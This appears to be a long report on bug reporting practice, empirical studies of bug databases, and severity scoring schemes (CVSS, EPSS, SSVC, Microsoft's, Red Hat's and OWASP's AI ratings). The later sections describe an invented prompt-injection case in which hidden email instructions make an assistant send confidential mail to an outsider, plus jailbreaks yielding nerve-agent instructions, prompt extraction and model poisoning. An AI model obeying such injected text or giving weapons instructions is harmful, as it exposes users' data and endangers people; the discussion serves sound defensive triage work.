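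The way a company counts bugs can bias reports before they reach the meeting. Kaner (2008), in *SW Testing as a Social Science*, discusses managers who predict the release date from a curve of new bugs per week. An earlier peak gives an earlier predicted date, so testers are under pressure early in the project to find as many bugs as possible quickly. They respond, for example, by testing features everyone already knows are broken. Later, when the manager wants the count to fall, a tester has a reason to hold reports back. *Lessons Learned* tells companies never to use the bug database to monitor the performance of programmers or testers.

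### Advocate or observer

Kaner thinks a tester can't avoid persuading people. His course workbook describes bug reports as persuasive documents and "not just neutral technical reports". The writer has to choose a symptom for the summary line and decide what to leave out. A tester who writes that "text may be affected in some cases" also influences the manager, who will probably do nothing about the bug. On this view, she may as well persuade on purpose, provided she does it honestly.

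*Advocacy vs Observation* finds the chapter on bug advocacy deeply contradictory. Some lessons describe the tester as an information service who reports accurately in a neutral tone, while others have her write sales documents and look for allies. The reviewer would have testers behave like research scientists, and compares an advocate to someone who stops measuring caffeine's effects on the body and demands that somebody do something about coffee. Once colleagues think a tester has an agenda, they start to handle, resist or avoid her. The reviewer objects most to involving affected stakeholders, because it looks like using their authority to push programmers into work they wouldn't otherwise do. But the reviewer also concedes that testers sometimes have to be advocates, and complains that the chapter gives too little guidance on when.

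Bach co-wrote the book, but he has since moved away somewhat from the idea of the tester as a salesman. In a comment under his 2020 article, he wrote that as a tester he isn't really concerned with whether developers fix bugs. He wants them to feel that he has given them a high-quality list to work with, and he doesn't count a reasonable decision not to fix something as a failure of reporting. Paul Szymkowiak, who had guided Kaner's work on the Rational course, suggested adding advocacy to Bach's list of the stages a bug report goes through. The tester would find out who might champion the bug, what they care about and how to win them over. In *Bug Pipeline Reaction*, Bach (2020) welcomed the argument but preferred his shorter list because he thought Szymkowiak's additions took attention away from the bug, though he acknowledged that this could be a matter of taste.

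Bolton is firmer about the limits of the job. In *Testers: Get Out of the Quality Assurance Business!* (2010), he calls testers "neither judge nor jury" and compares them to sensory instruments. In slides that DevelopSense published in 2014, Bach and Bolton say that a tester needn't know for sure that something is a bug, and that deciding is not her job. They say she does need a justified belief that it might be one, and that she will lose credibility if she can't explain that belief.

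Both still want testers to do more than list facts. Bach's article says a tester must be able to explain why a bug matters, and their 2017 course notes recommend summaries that grab attention and compel action, like newspaper headlines. The notes also suggest building sympathy for the person the problem harms. This seems little different from what Kaner calls advocacy, and a good part of the dispute is about the word itself. Bolton even supports his own position with a line from Kaner, who wrote in 2009 that the tester doesn't have to recommend how the product should work, and that her task is to "expose credible concerns to the stakeholders".

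Kaner's approach also includes safeguards against distortion. The course outline tells testers to show bugs in their "harshest honest light", which means the worst consequence they can demonstrate and nothing beyond it, and the manager controls priority. According to the workbook, the purpose is to help stakeholders make wise decisions about which bugs to fix, so a report has served its purpose even if the manager fully understands the bug and defers it.

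These safeguards work less well against bias in choosing which bugs to investigate. If a tester spends a day looking for the worst symptom of one bug and files another after five minutes, she has ranked them before anyone else sees them, even though both reports may be accurate. Bach and Bolton's notes offer a partial remedy by asking testers to describe how they tested, how good that testing was, and what they left untested. A manager who knows nobody followed up the second bug can ask for another hour's work on it.

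The disagreement about allies is real. Telling the head of technical support about a fault that her staff will have to explain to customers gives her information she needs. But the reviewer is right to object to asking a director to pressure a programmer. The advice to involve affected stakeholders is loose enough to allow both.

### Who decides whether to ship

Kaner, Bach and Pettichord encourage testers to argue for fixes but not to decide whether to release the product. An early lesson in *Lessons Learned* is titled "Never be the gatekeeper!", and a later one tells testers not to sign off to approve a release, though they may sign that they have tested the product to their own satisfaction. If testers write a release report, it should describe their work and results and list the remaining bugs, but not give their opinion of the product. *Lessons Learned* also suggests including the ten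 worst things critics might say, so that the manager can imagine the bad review before deciding.

Their main reason is that testers lack the authority such a decision needs. Some test groups are proud of having the final word on shipping and call themselves "quality assurance". In the class that Rational Software transcribed, Kaner said he asks people who insist on this whether their group works out what customers need, hires and trains the programmers, or controls the budget for technical support. A group that does none of these things can't assure quality and can only report on it. It probably also knows little about the company's contracts, its cash or a competitor's launch date, any of which could make a delay more expensive than the bug. The chapter on managing a testing project therefore describes testers as providing services to the project.

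In *Pressing the Green Button* (DevelopSense, 2018), Bolton describes a tester who wrote to him and had only nominal authority to approve work. The company's software gave the tester a green "approve" button and a red "reject" button, and the client generally didn't see the work until the tester pressed the green one. Approval was supposed to mean that the product had no errors and would satisfy a client the tester had never met. The tester began rejecting work for a single minor fault, which pushed projects over budget and annoyed developers who had been friendly. The tester expected that everyone would soon demand approval and later ask why the tester had given it.

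Bolton advises testers to accept such a power if it comes with a manager's title, authority and salary, and otherwise to decline politely. If the software requires a tester to click either "Approve" or "Reject", she should announce what each means. "Approve" means that she isn't aware of any problem in the area that threatens the product, the project or the business. "Reject" means that she knows of such a problem, or has reason to think there may be one she hasn't had the chance to find.

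Others describe the same trap. In *Falsely Responsible*, a post on Microsoft's site, a chief executive learns that the product is late because a tester hasn't signed off on it, and decides to get rid of the tester. In *Don't Be the Quality Gatekeeper*, Nkosi observes that when testers act as gatekeepers, people blame them for any serious fault that gets through. He recommends that they "hold up the mirror" to the project by keeping a log of risks and reporting good news along with bad.

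Giving testers a veto over releases would correct one bias but introduce another. A manager with a deadline has good reason to play down a bug, and a tester with a veto could stop her. But a tester who gets the blame for every escaped fault, but little for delay, has good reason to keep blocking releases. In *Have you ever stopped a release because of an unexpected bug*, a discussion on a testers' forum, one contributor describes holding back a web application because customers couldn't narrow their search results, and still thinks it was the right call. Another replies that the decision belongs to a product owner or project manager, not to testers. The first contributor may not disagree, since they write that "we" made the decision, and testers without a veto can still use their evidence to persuade whoever decides.

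Managers who do decide need better information than a yes or no. Bolton quotes Michel Kraaij, a tester whose managers used to ask him whether a product was good enough to go live. He gave his personal opinion, and they took it as fact, although he hadn't tested every situation and didn't know the whole context. A pass rate is little better because, as Bach and Bolton point out, 90% can mean nine tests out of ten or 900 out of 1,000, and tests vary widely in value. They would give the manager a list of known problems and an outline of what nobody has tested yet. They also recommend careful wording, such as writing "I have not yet seen the feature fail" instead of "the feature worked".

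## What studies of bug databases found about which reports get fixed

Kaner and his co-authors based their advice on what they had seen in companies and classrooms. Researchers can now compare it with the bug databases of open-source projects, which are usually public. A large project's database holds tens of thousands of reports and records what happened to each one. Researchers can tell fairly well from these records which kinds of reports tend to get fixed. The reasons are much harder to establish, because nobody assigns good and bad reports to bugs at random.

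### What developers want in a report

For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2010), Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues surveyed people from three open-source organizations: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; Eclipse, which makes a program for writing software; and Apache, known for its web server. They wrote to 872 developers and 1,354 reporters, all experienced, and 466 replied. After removing replies that contradicted themselves, they kept 130 from developers and 215 from reporters. The paper extends a 2008 paper of the same title by Bettenburg, Just and colleagues.

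From a list of 16 items, each developer ticked everything they had used to fix bugs, then up to three that had helped most. Steps to reproduce came clearly first, followed by stack traces, which list what a program was doing internally when it failed, and test cases, which trigger the failure. The worst problems were mistakes in the steps and missing information. This supports Kaner's advice to replicate and isolate a bug before reporting it. The result probably holds in companies too. Laukkanen and Mäntylä repeated the survey with 74 developers at six software organizations and got a consistent answer, according to *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026).

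Reporters mostly know what developers need. Their ranking of how helpful they thought each item would be had a correlation of 0.84 with the developers' own ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the correlation between what developers considered important and what reporters supplied was close to zero. Reporters found test cases the hardest item to provide, and many also had trouble with the steps to reproduce the bug. Telling people to include the steps may therefore achieve little unless someone also teaches them how to find the steps, as Kaner's course does.

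The reports developers say they prefer in a survey may not be the ones they fix, so Zimmermann and colleagues also examined 50,000 reports from each organization's database. In all three, developers fixed bugs sooner if the report had a stack trace or was easy to read, with short words and sentences. At Mozilla, reports with code samples were more likely to lead to a fix. The researchers list these patterns as statistically significant without giving their size, and in a sample of 150,000 even a tiny difference can be significant. The cause is also unclear. Crashes leave stack traces, unlike bugs such as a misplaced button, so a trace may be a sign of a more serious bug.

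Developers also rated the quality of 289 reports from one to five, and the ratings had almost no correlation with how long the bugs took to fix. The researchers' explanation is that a poor report can describe an urgent problem, while a well-written one can describe a problem that is hard to solve. The result doesn't contradict Kaner, who thinks the report matters most when a bug looks minor. One developer in the survey agreed with him, writing that serious defects get prompt attention and lesser ones get attention according to how clear they are. A fairer test of Kaner's view would compare good and bad reports of minor bugs only, and look at whether developers fixed them at all.

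The researchers trained a program to sort reports into bad, neutral and good. Its best versions agreed with the developers 43% to 50% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Readability and itemized lists were among the features that best separated good reports from bad ones for every organization, which is modest support for numbered steps and plain sentences. The evidence on tone is mixed. One developer warned that rude or sarcastic reports don't help the people who write them, but developers seemed more tolerant of harsh reports than other reporters were.

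The survey gives less support to the advice in *Lessons Learned in Software Testing* that testers should leave the solution to the programmer. Developers rated some Apache reports much higher than reporters did, and several of these included an analysis of the faulty file or even a patch (a proposed change to the code). But many people who can write such a report are insiders. A tester who guesses at the cause without knowing the code could easily send the programmer to the wrong place.

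Kaner's advice to maximize (look for a worse symptom) and externalize (show the consequences for customers) remains untested here, because none of the 16 items covers either.

### The reporter's reputation

Bach and Bolton tell testers to be credible above all, and one large study is consistent with that advice. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues examined bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7 and surveyed 358 Microsoft employees. Bugs were more likely to get fixed if the person who reported them had a better reputation. They were also more likely to get fixed if the people handling them were on the same team or worked near each other.

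In this kind of research, "reputation" has a narrow meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues give a formula based on earlier work by Hooimeijer and Weimer:

reputation = (earlier reports that led to a fix) / (all earlier reports + 1)

A tester who has filed 59 reports, 45 of which led to fixes, scores 45/60, or 0.75, and a newcomer scores 0. Adding 1 to the number of reports prevents division by zero and favours people who report often, so someone with one fix from one report scores only 0.5.

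The formula does not measure trust. A tester who is good at finding serious bugs will have a high score and keep getting her bugs fixed, even if no developer ever looks at her name. The same is true of a tester assigned to a part of the product whose programmers have time to spare. Testers with high scores may also write better reports. In the Eclipse data, people who had filed more reports in the past received slightly higher ratings for report quality, with a correlation of 0.20.

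Trust in the reporter probably plays some part in which reports get fixed. A developer told Zimmermann and colleagues that well-known reporters get more attention even when their reports are vague, and that developers will spend longer trying to reproduce their bugs. This is one person's account and doesn't show how large the effect is. A company could measure this by hiding the reporter's name on a random half of new reports. If well-known reporters had no advantage on that half, their usual advantage came from trust.

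The finding about teams and distance is just as hard to interpret. People who sit together can explain a bug in person, and the database doesn't record the conversation. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a study at Microsoft by Aranda and Venolia, who found that employees discuss many bugs before anyone files a report. So in a company, some of the advocacy may happen before the report exists. But bugs that stay within one team may also be simpler.

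### Reports that nobody could reproduce

For *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (2014), Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah collected 188,319 reports from five open-source projects and one company that makes mobile apps. Developers had marked 32,124 of them, or 17%, as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox. These reports stayed active for a median of 154 days, compared with 40 days for the other reports, but received about as many comments.

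The researchers read 1,643 of the non-reproducible reports and sorted them by cause. The right-hand column matches each cause with advice from Kaner and others.

| Why the developer could not reproduce the bug | Share | Advice that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A change made for another bug had probably fixed it already | 45% | Try the newest version and search existing reports |
| The reporter had different settings, software or hardware | 24% | Try a second machine and compare the two |
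| The report had too little information | 14% | Write down every step from a clean start |
| The reporter and the developer expected different behaviour | 12% | Explain why the behaviour is a problem |
| The failure occurred at random | 3% | Give the number of failures and attempts |
| Other causes, such as a mistake by the reporter | 2% | Repeat the steps before filing |

These shares overrepresent the company's reports, which made up 39% of those the researchers read but only 2% of all the non-reproducible ones. Even so, they are a useful check on Black's list of reasons why developers send reports back. Differences between machines and disputes over what the program should do together account for over a third of the cases. Random failures are rarer than his list might suggest, and reports with too little information explain only about one case in seven. The most common cause, which he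 didn't mention, is that the bug had already gone. A red team probing a language model would probably put far more of its findings in the "random" row.

Developers later marked only 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues checked 120 of these by hand and found code changes for about two-thirds of them, or roughly 2% of all non-reproducible reports. That is well below the one in ten that Bach would have settled for, but it is a low estimate of how many described real faults. Most of the 45% in the table's first row had been real, and a developer who can't reproduce a fault usually can't fix it. Some reports were also marked as non-reproducible without anyone trying to reproduce the fault, because Firefox's database did this automatically if a report had gone a long time without comment and nobody responded to a final warning.

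At the company, 17% of the non-reproducible reports were later marked "fixed". The researchers suggest that companies have more at stake and try harder, but they also say this one may just have had a policy of closing reports quickly.

More detail can persuade a developer to fix a bug. One Eclipse developer could not see a fault until the reporter described it more precisely. He then clicked the "Apply" button several times, saw the problem and promised a fix within a minute. Dismissing a report can also backfire. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues describe a person who told Facebook about a flaw that let anyone post on other users' walls. Facebook's engineers replied that the report lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the problem, and took no action. The person then exposed the flaw publicly.

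### How far to trust the labels

All these studies depend on what people entered in the database, and the entries are often wrong or at least disputable. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined 7,401 reports that developers on five open-source projects had marked as fixed. Two of the researchers spent 725 hours sorting the reports by the kind of work the developers had done. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% had led to something other than fixing faulty code, such as an improvement, a new feature or a change to the documentation.

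In one case, a user of the web server Tomcat complained that the program ignored a setting, and the developers responded by correcting the setting's spelling in the manual. Under the researchers' rules this was a request for documentation, though it was a bug under Myers's definition, which depends on the user's reasonable expectations. The researchers also counted it as an improvement, not a bug fix, when developers brought an existing feature into line with its specification, which is almost the reverse of the definition in the University of Washington's notes. So the figure of 33.8% partly reflects a strict definition. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that users and developers understand the word "bug" differently, and that developers should in principle fix whatever bothers a user, whether or not it counts as a bug.

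In a study of advocacy, it may be fair to count a corrected manual as a success, since the reporter got something useful. Recording it as a bug fix is a more serious problem for people who use the database to find faulty code. In these projects, 39% of the files linked to a bug in the records had never had one.

People often rate the severity of the same bug differently. In *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015) examined duplicates, which are separate reports of the same defect. In OpenOffice, 28.9% of the duplicates belonged to a group with conflicting severity ratings, compared with 36.6% in Mozilla and 50.8% in Eclipse. The researchers read 1,394 reports from such groups and confirmed that 95% of the groups described a single problem. One person had reported the same Eclipse bug twice, with a different severity each time.

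The 51% figure for Eclipse isn't the chance that two people disagree, because if one report in a group of five has a different rating, all five count as inconsistent. A group split between "critical" and "major" also counts the same as one split between "blocker" and "trivial". Tian and colleagues left out every report rated "normal", because many people never change that default. The result still supports Kaner, Falk and Nguyen's decision to use only three grades, though the study didn't test whether three would work better than the six in Bugzilla, the database software that all three projects used.

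Some of the disagreement may arise because reporters saw different symptoms of the same defect. A user who loses a document will rate the defect differently from one who sees only a flicker, and both ratings will be right for what each user saw. Maximizing should reduce this kind of disagreement, but the researchers didn't record which symptom each reporter had seen, so their figures can't confirm it.

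An inaccurate severity rating can affect what gets fixed, and earlier research cited by Tian and colleagues found that over 90% of reports keep their original rating to the end. Tian and colleagues received answers from only 21 developers, but 16 of them considered severity always or most of the time when resolving a bug, and two-thirds said it helped them decide what to work on first. The developers who answered Zimmermann and colleagues, however, rarely used severity when fixing bugs. Both findings can be true because a rating helps developers choose which bug to work on but doesn't help them find its cause.

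Programs that predict severity learn from these same ratings. Tian and colleagues trained four of them on data with more and more inconsistent ratings, and their predictions generally got worse. To score the predictions, the researchers used a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement between the program's ratings and people's, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that random ratings would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The measure squares each difference, so a rating four levels out counts sixteen times as much as a rating one level out. This suits severity ratings better than a simple count of errors, and it would suit disagreements between people too.

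### Two reports of the same defect

Testing whether a report's wording affects the decision to fix a bug requires differently worded reports of the same defect. Duplicate reports come close to meeting this requirement. Huo, Ding and colleagues compared duplicates written by experts, meaning anyone who had contributed code to the project, with those written by other people in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Expert Knowledge on Bug Reports*. Non-experts described the same bug in more similar language than experts did. The researchers also gave both kinds of report to two software tools. The difference in language had no effect on a tool that suggests which developer should handle a bug, but it did affect one that searches the code for the faulty file.

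Duplicates can't show much about the decision to fix a bug, because repairing the defect resolves all the reports of it, including the bad ones. They can still add useful evidence. Zimmermann and colleagues found that Eclipse's duplicates added an average of 0.9 stack traces per bug that the original report lacked, and developers didn't consider duplicates much of a problem. A tester who follows Kaner's advice to search the database and finds her bug already reported should add any new evidence to the existing report.

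None of these studies tested maximizing and externalizing in a direct experiment, so the case for these techniques still rests mainly on testers' experience. Such an experiment would be simple to design. A researcher could give half of a group of managers the early version of the report on the vanishing paragraph and the other half the final version, then ask each manager whether to fix the bug before release. Other versions could leave out only the worse symptom, or only the calls to technical support.

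Such experiments are easier to run on software repair agents, which are AI programs that read a bug report, look for the fault and write a fix. A researcher can give an agent the same defect a hundred times with a different report each time, whereas a programmer would remember the answer after the first. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* examines which kinds of information make a report useful to an agent. Such experiments measure how well a report helps with a repair, but not whether it persuades anyone that the repair is worth making. If agents make fixes cheap, cost will become a weaker objection, but a manager close to a release will still have to decide whether to risk the change.

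## Severity scores in software security and their extension to AI systems

Two people who report the same bug often rate its severity differently, as the duplicate reports in Eclipse's database showed. Within one company, a manager can settle the disagreement at a triage meeting. That doesn't work for a security flaw in a widely used program, because thousands of organizations have to decide separately how quickly to install the fix. Security teams therefore publish their rating rules in advance. Some use a formula that turns facts about a flaw into a number, and others use a bug bar, which is a table that assigns severity levels to types of flaw. People still argue about the ratings, but they are more likely to argue about whether an attacker needs a password than about how bad the flaw seems.

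The best-known severity formula is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a US nonprofit that helps security teams respond to incidents. A company usually scores flaws in its own products and publishes the "base score", which covers only the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across customers.

### How CVSS produces a score

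In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions. Four concern how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something. Three concern the damage, meaning the loss of confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (the system stops working). The remaining question is about "scope", or whether the damage reaches parts of the system under separate control. If it doesn't, the formula is:

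Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the damage is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. *AV* (attack vector), *AC* (attack complexity), *PR* (privileges required) and *UI* (user interaction) describe how easy the attack is. If all three damage values are 0, the base score is 0 however easy the attack is.

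In an invented example, an AI assistant reads a company's email and answers questions about it. An outsider sends an employee a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant responds by sending the outsider the employee's confidential mail. The attack works over a network (0.85) and reliably (0.77), and it needs no account (0.85) and no action by the employee (0.85). The loss of confidentiality is high, and there is no other damage.

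Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Base score = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and anything above that "critical". If the employee had to click a link first, *UI* would fall to 0.62 and the score to 6.5, which is "medium".

The constants are based on expert judgment, though they look more scientific. FIRST's working group sorted real flaws into severity levels, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until its results fell within half a point of the intended level. The score consistently summarizes those experts' judgments, but it doesn't measure damage, financial or otherwise.

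Suppose that an employee asks the same assistant how to make a nerve agent, and it gives working instructions. No secrets have leaked, no data has changed and the assistant is still running, so *C*, *I* and *A* are all zero and the base score is 0, the same as for a refusal. An analyst might count the assistant's corrupted behaviour as a small loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 5.3. That reading doesn't fit FIRST's definition of a low integrity loss well, since the definition involves modified data, and it would give the same score to an assistant that someone had tricked into swearing.

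CVSS is also poorly suited to attacks that work only some of the time. Attack complexity has two values: "low" means the attacker can expect repeatable success, and "high" means success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. If the hidden instructions worked on one attempt in five, an analyst might choose "high", and the score would drop to 5.9, even though an attacker who sent the message twenty times would probably succeed at least once.

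Version 3.1 offers an optional adjustment for doubtful reports, called "report confidence". FIRST's example of the lowest level is an intermittent crash that nobody can reproduce. At that level the analyst multiplies the score by 0.92, which would lower the email flaw from 7.5 ("high") to 6.9 ("medium"). The adjusted score mixes how bad a flaw is with how sure anyone is that it exists, two things that Kaner's report form kept separate.

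FIRST dropped report confidence from version 4.0, released in 2023. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the other changes. Analysts now rate damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, which replaces the awkward question about scope. They can also record whether a victim takes part passively or has to do something active. New supplemental ratings, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack, don't affect the score. The damage that analysts rate is still mainly loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

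The new version also discourages people from relying on the base score alone. Scores now carry a label showing what went into them, so "CVSS-B" is a base score and "CVSS-BTE" also accounts for current threats and the customer's own systems. The security company Rapid7 (2023) explains that the base score measures severity and should not be used on its own to assess risk. If a customer supplies no information about threats or its own systems, version 4.0 assumes the worst case, according to FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

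### Do scorers agree?

A published formula ensures that two analysts who give the same answers get the same score, but their answers may differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a national database of software flaws, compares its answers with those of organizations that submit scores.

One of these organizations is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2025) shows agreement on 266 of 320 answers (83.1%). Agreement was much lower for a software company in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025* (2025), at 140 of 264 answers (53%). For one flaw, the company answered that an attacker needed local access and high privileges, while NIST's analyst thought that anyone on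 the network could attack without privileges.

Two submitters are too few to show how well scorers agree in general, and NIST isn't necessarily right when it and a submitter differ. The percentages also include agreement by chance, which must be considerable when each question has only two to four possible answers. The company's case suggests why outsiders check scores, since a supplier that finds reasons to think its flaws are hard to exploit will publish lower scores.

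### From severity to priority

CVSS was meant to measure severity, but many organizations used it to set priority by fixing everything above a certain score first. FIRST itself says the number of customers, the money at stake and danger to life are outside the scope of CVSS. A rule based only on the score also stops a manager from giving a severe flaw low priority.

The practice also wastes effort, because attackers never use many of the flaws with high scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. This finding concerns how well scores predict attacks, though, and a flaw that exposes every customer's password is still worse than one that exposes a version number.

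The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was a response to this problem. It estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 pieces of information, including data on attacks that security companies have seen. According to Resilient Cyber, an organization that follows EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based strategy.

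Suppose a company has time to repair only one of two flaws. The first has a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, and the second scores 7.5 and has a 40% chance. Unless the first would do several hundred times as much damage, the company should repair the second. EPSS alone is not enough for that comparison, because it contains no information about which machines the company has or what they are worth. It also covers only flaws listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. A red-team finding about a model's output usually has no CVE entry and no history of attacks from which to estimate the chance of exploitation.

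Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the overall score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions in turn, following a branch for each answer until reaching an action, such as repairing the flaw at once or waiting for the next regular update. "Stakeholder-specific" means that a software company and a hospital that uses its software can have different trees, because they make different decisions. A manager who disagrees with the result can see which answer led to it.

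The US government has moved in this direction. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of a repair on four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited?
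- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every flaw in the CVE catalogue, so an agency only has to answer the first. Each question has two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations, and these fit in a small table. None of the questions requires a CVSS score. Resilient Cyber says the directive replaces CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC.

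The directive revokes two earlier ones, according to the news site Executive Gov. One, from 2019, covered systems exposed to the internet, and the other, from 2021, created the catalogue of exploited flaws. The catalogue remains, but a flaw's presence there is now one factor among four. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, is making its matching rules mandatory by December 7, 2026. CISA made the change partly because AI has increased the number of flaws people find and shortened the time available to repair them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

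### Microsoft's bug bar for AI

Microsoft has long used a bug bar to triage reports of ordinary security flaws. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement for systems that learn from data. It describes nine threats, such as corrupting training data, copying a model by asking it many questions, or using coloured light to stop a self-driving car from recognizing a stop sign. The current version refers readers to a separate classification of severity levels by the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that receives outside reports.

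The 2019 supplement covers only deliberate attacks. Its nearest equivalent to a jailbreak is "reprogramming", in which someone gets a system to do a task its creator never intended, such as using a face recognition service to help make deepfakes. Marshall and colleagues class this as abuse and recommend closing the offender's account.

Microsoft's Security Response Center published its own classification, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, in August 2023. It introduced three categories: manipulating a model's answers, manipulating the model during training, and working out confidential information from what the model reveals. Text inserted into a prompt counted as a vulnerability only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it carry out a completely different task. Testers who reported that altered inputs led to wrong answers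 had to show that this happened consistently and harmed security.

Microsoft also excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker would see. This makes sense for security, because people who trick a chatbot into insulting them harm nobody else. But the rule also excluded most jailbreaks, since the person who asks for dangerous instructions is usually the one who receives them. Microsoft encouraged researchers to send such cases to the product's feedback channel, like any other bug that isn't a security flaw.

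On its current page, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that takes another user's data, or performs a privileged action on that user's behalf, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click at least once. The email flaw in the example would therefore be Critical, although its CVSS base score is only "high". Ratings for leaked information depend on how confidential it is. Extracting another user's confidential input is Important, while copying a highly confidential model is Critical.

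In 2023 Microsoft listed extraction of the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything, as a type of vulnerability. On the current page, Microsoft states that it is not one, so a red team that extracts system prompts from Microsoft's products now has nothing to report under this heading. The change is reasonable, because users can often get a model to repeat its instructions, and a company that puts a password in them has made a mistake that a severity rating won't fix.

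The current page also has a section on harmful content, which includes hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, false information about elections, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft decides only whether such a report is in scope for investigation and gives it no severity rating, so reports of nerve agent instructions and of a slur could both be in scope without the testers learning which Microsoft considers worse. The decision depends on how detailed the answer is, how easily people could find the information elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and invites reports to help it develop its standards.

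### Red Hat and OWASP

The open-source software company Red Hat rates flaws in the AI models it supplies on a similar four-level scale. Its top two levels, like Microsoft's, cover attacks on other users' data and differ in whether the victim has to do something for the attack to work. Attacks that make a model unavailable are rated Moderate. Poisoning a model by retraining it on malicious data is rated Low, which seems lenient because the model may then give wrong or malicious answers to everyone who uses it. A rating doesn't change if someone later publishes a ready-made attack, so it measures only severity, and customers have to assess current threats themselves.

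Red Hat treats harmful content as an "AI safety" issue, and does not class safety issues as vulnerabilities. It defines a safety issue as unexpected behaviour that does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability and that falls outside the model's intended purpose, as stated in its model card (a document describing the model). The model card therefore serves as a specification and, like any specification, may contain errors.

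The table applies these scales to the email assistant.

| What happens | CVSS 3.1 base score | Microsoft | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's message takes an employee's confidential mail, with no click | 7.5 (high) | Critical | Critical |
| The same, but the employee has to click a link | 6.5 (medium) | Important | Important |
| An employee gets instructions for a nerve agent | 0 | In or out of scope, with no severity rating | Not a vulnerability |

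These ratings take little account of what else the assistant can do. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's live systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit group, has tried to address this with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the current version in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. This version is for AI agents, which are models that pursue goals and act through other programs.

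An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, *B*, and then rates the agent on ten factors. These include how far it acts without human approval, which tools it controls, whether it remembers earlier sessions, and how much its behaviour varies when the input is the same. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and their sum is *F*. The formula that OWASP gives is equivalent to:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

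*T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* runs from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection. The agent's abilities thus raise the severity score part of the way from the flaw's own score to 10.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but *F* is 6.5, so the formula gives 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 7.1. OWASP recommends limiting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or adding human oversight, because patching the underlying flaw would do little. Including this advice with the score is useful because the person who decides on a fix may not otherwise think of it.

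The score itself deserves less confidence. The same flaw would score 3.1 if the attack were only theoretical and the protection strong, so the score depends heavily on two judgements that people could easily dispute. OWASP describes its lower limit for *M* as provisional. It also warns assessors not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 isn't the same size as the step from 9 to 10. Yet the formula adds and multiplies ratings as though the steps were equal.

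AIVSS also pushes scores upward. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low under CVSS. After the AIVSS adjustment, seven are critical and three are high. High scores are to be expected because OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, but the AIVSS ratings are less useful than the CVSS ratings to a manager who can repair only three of the ten.

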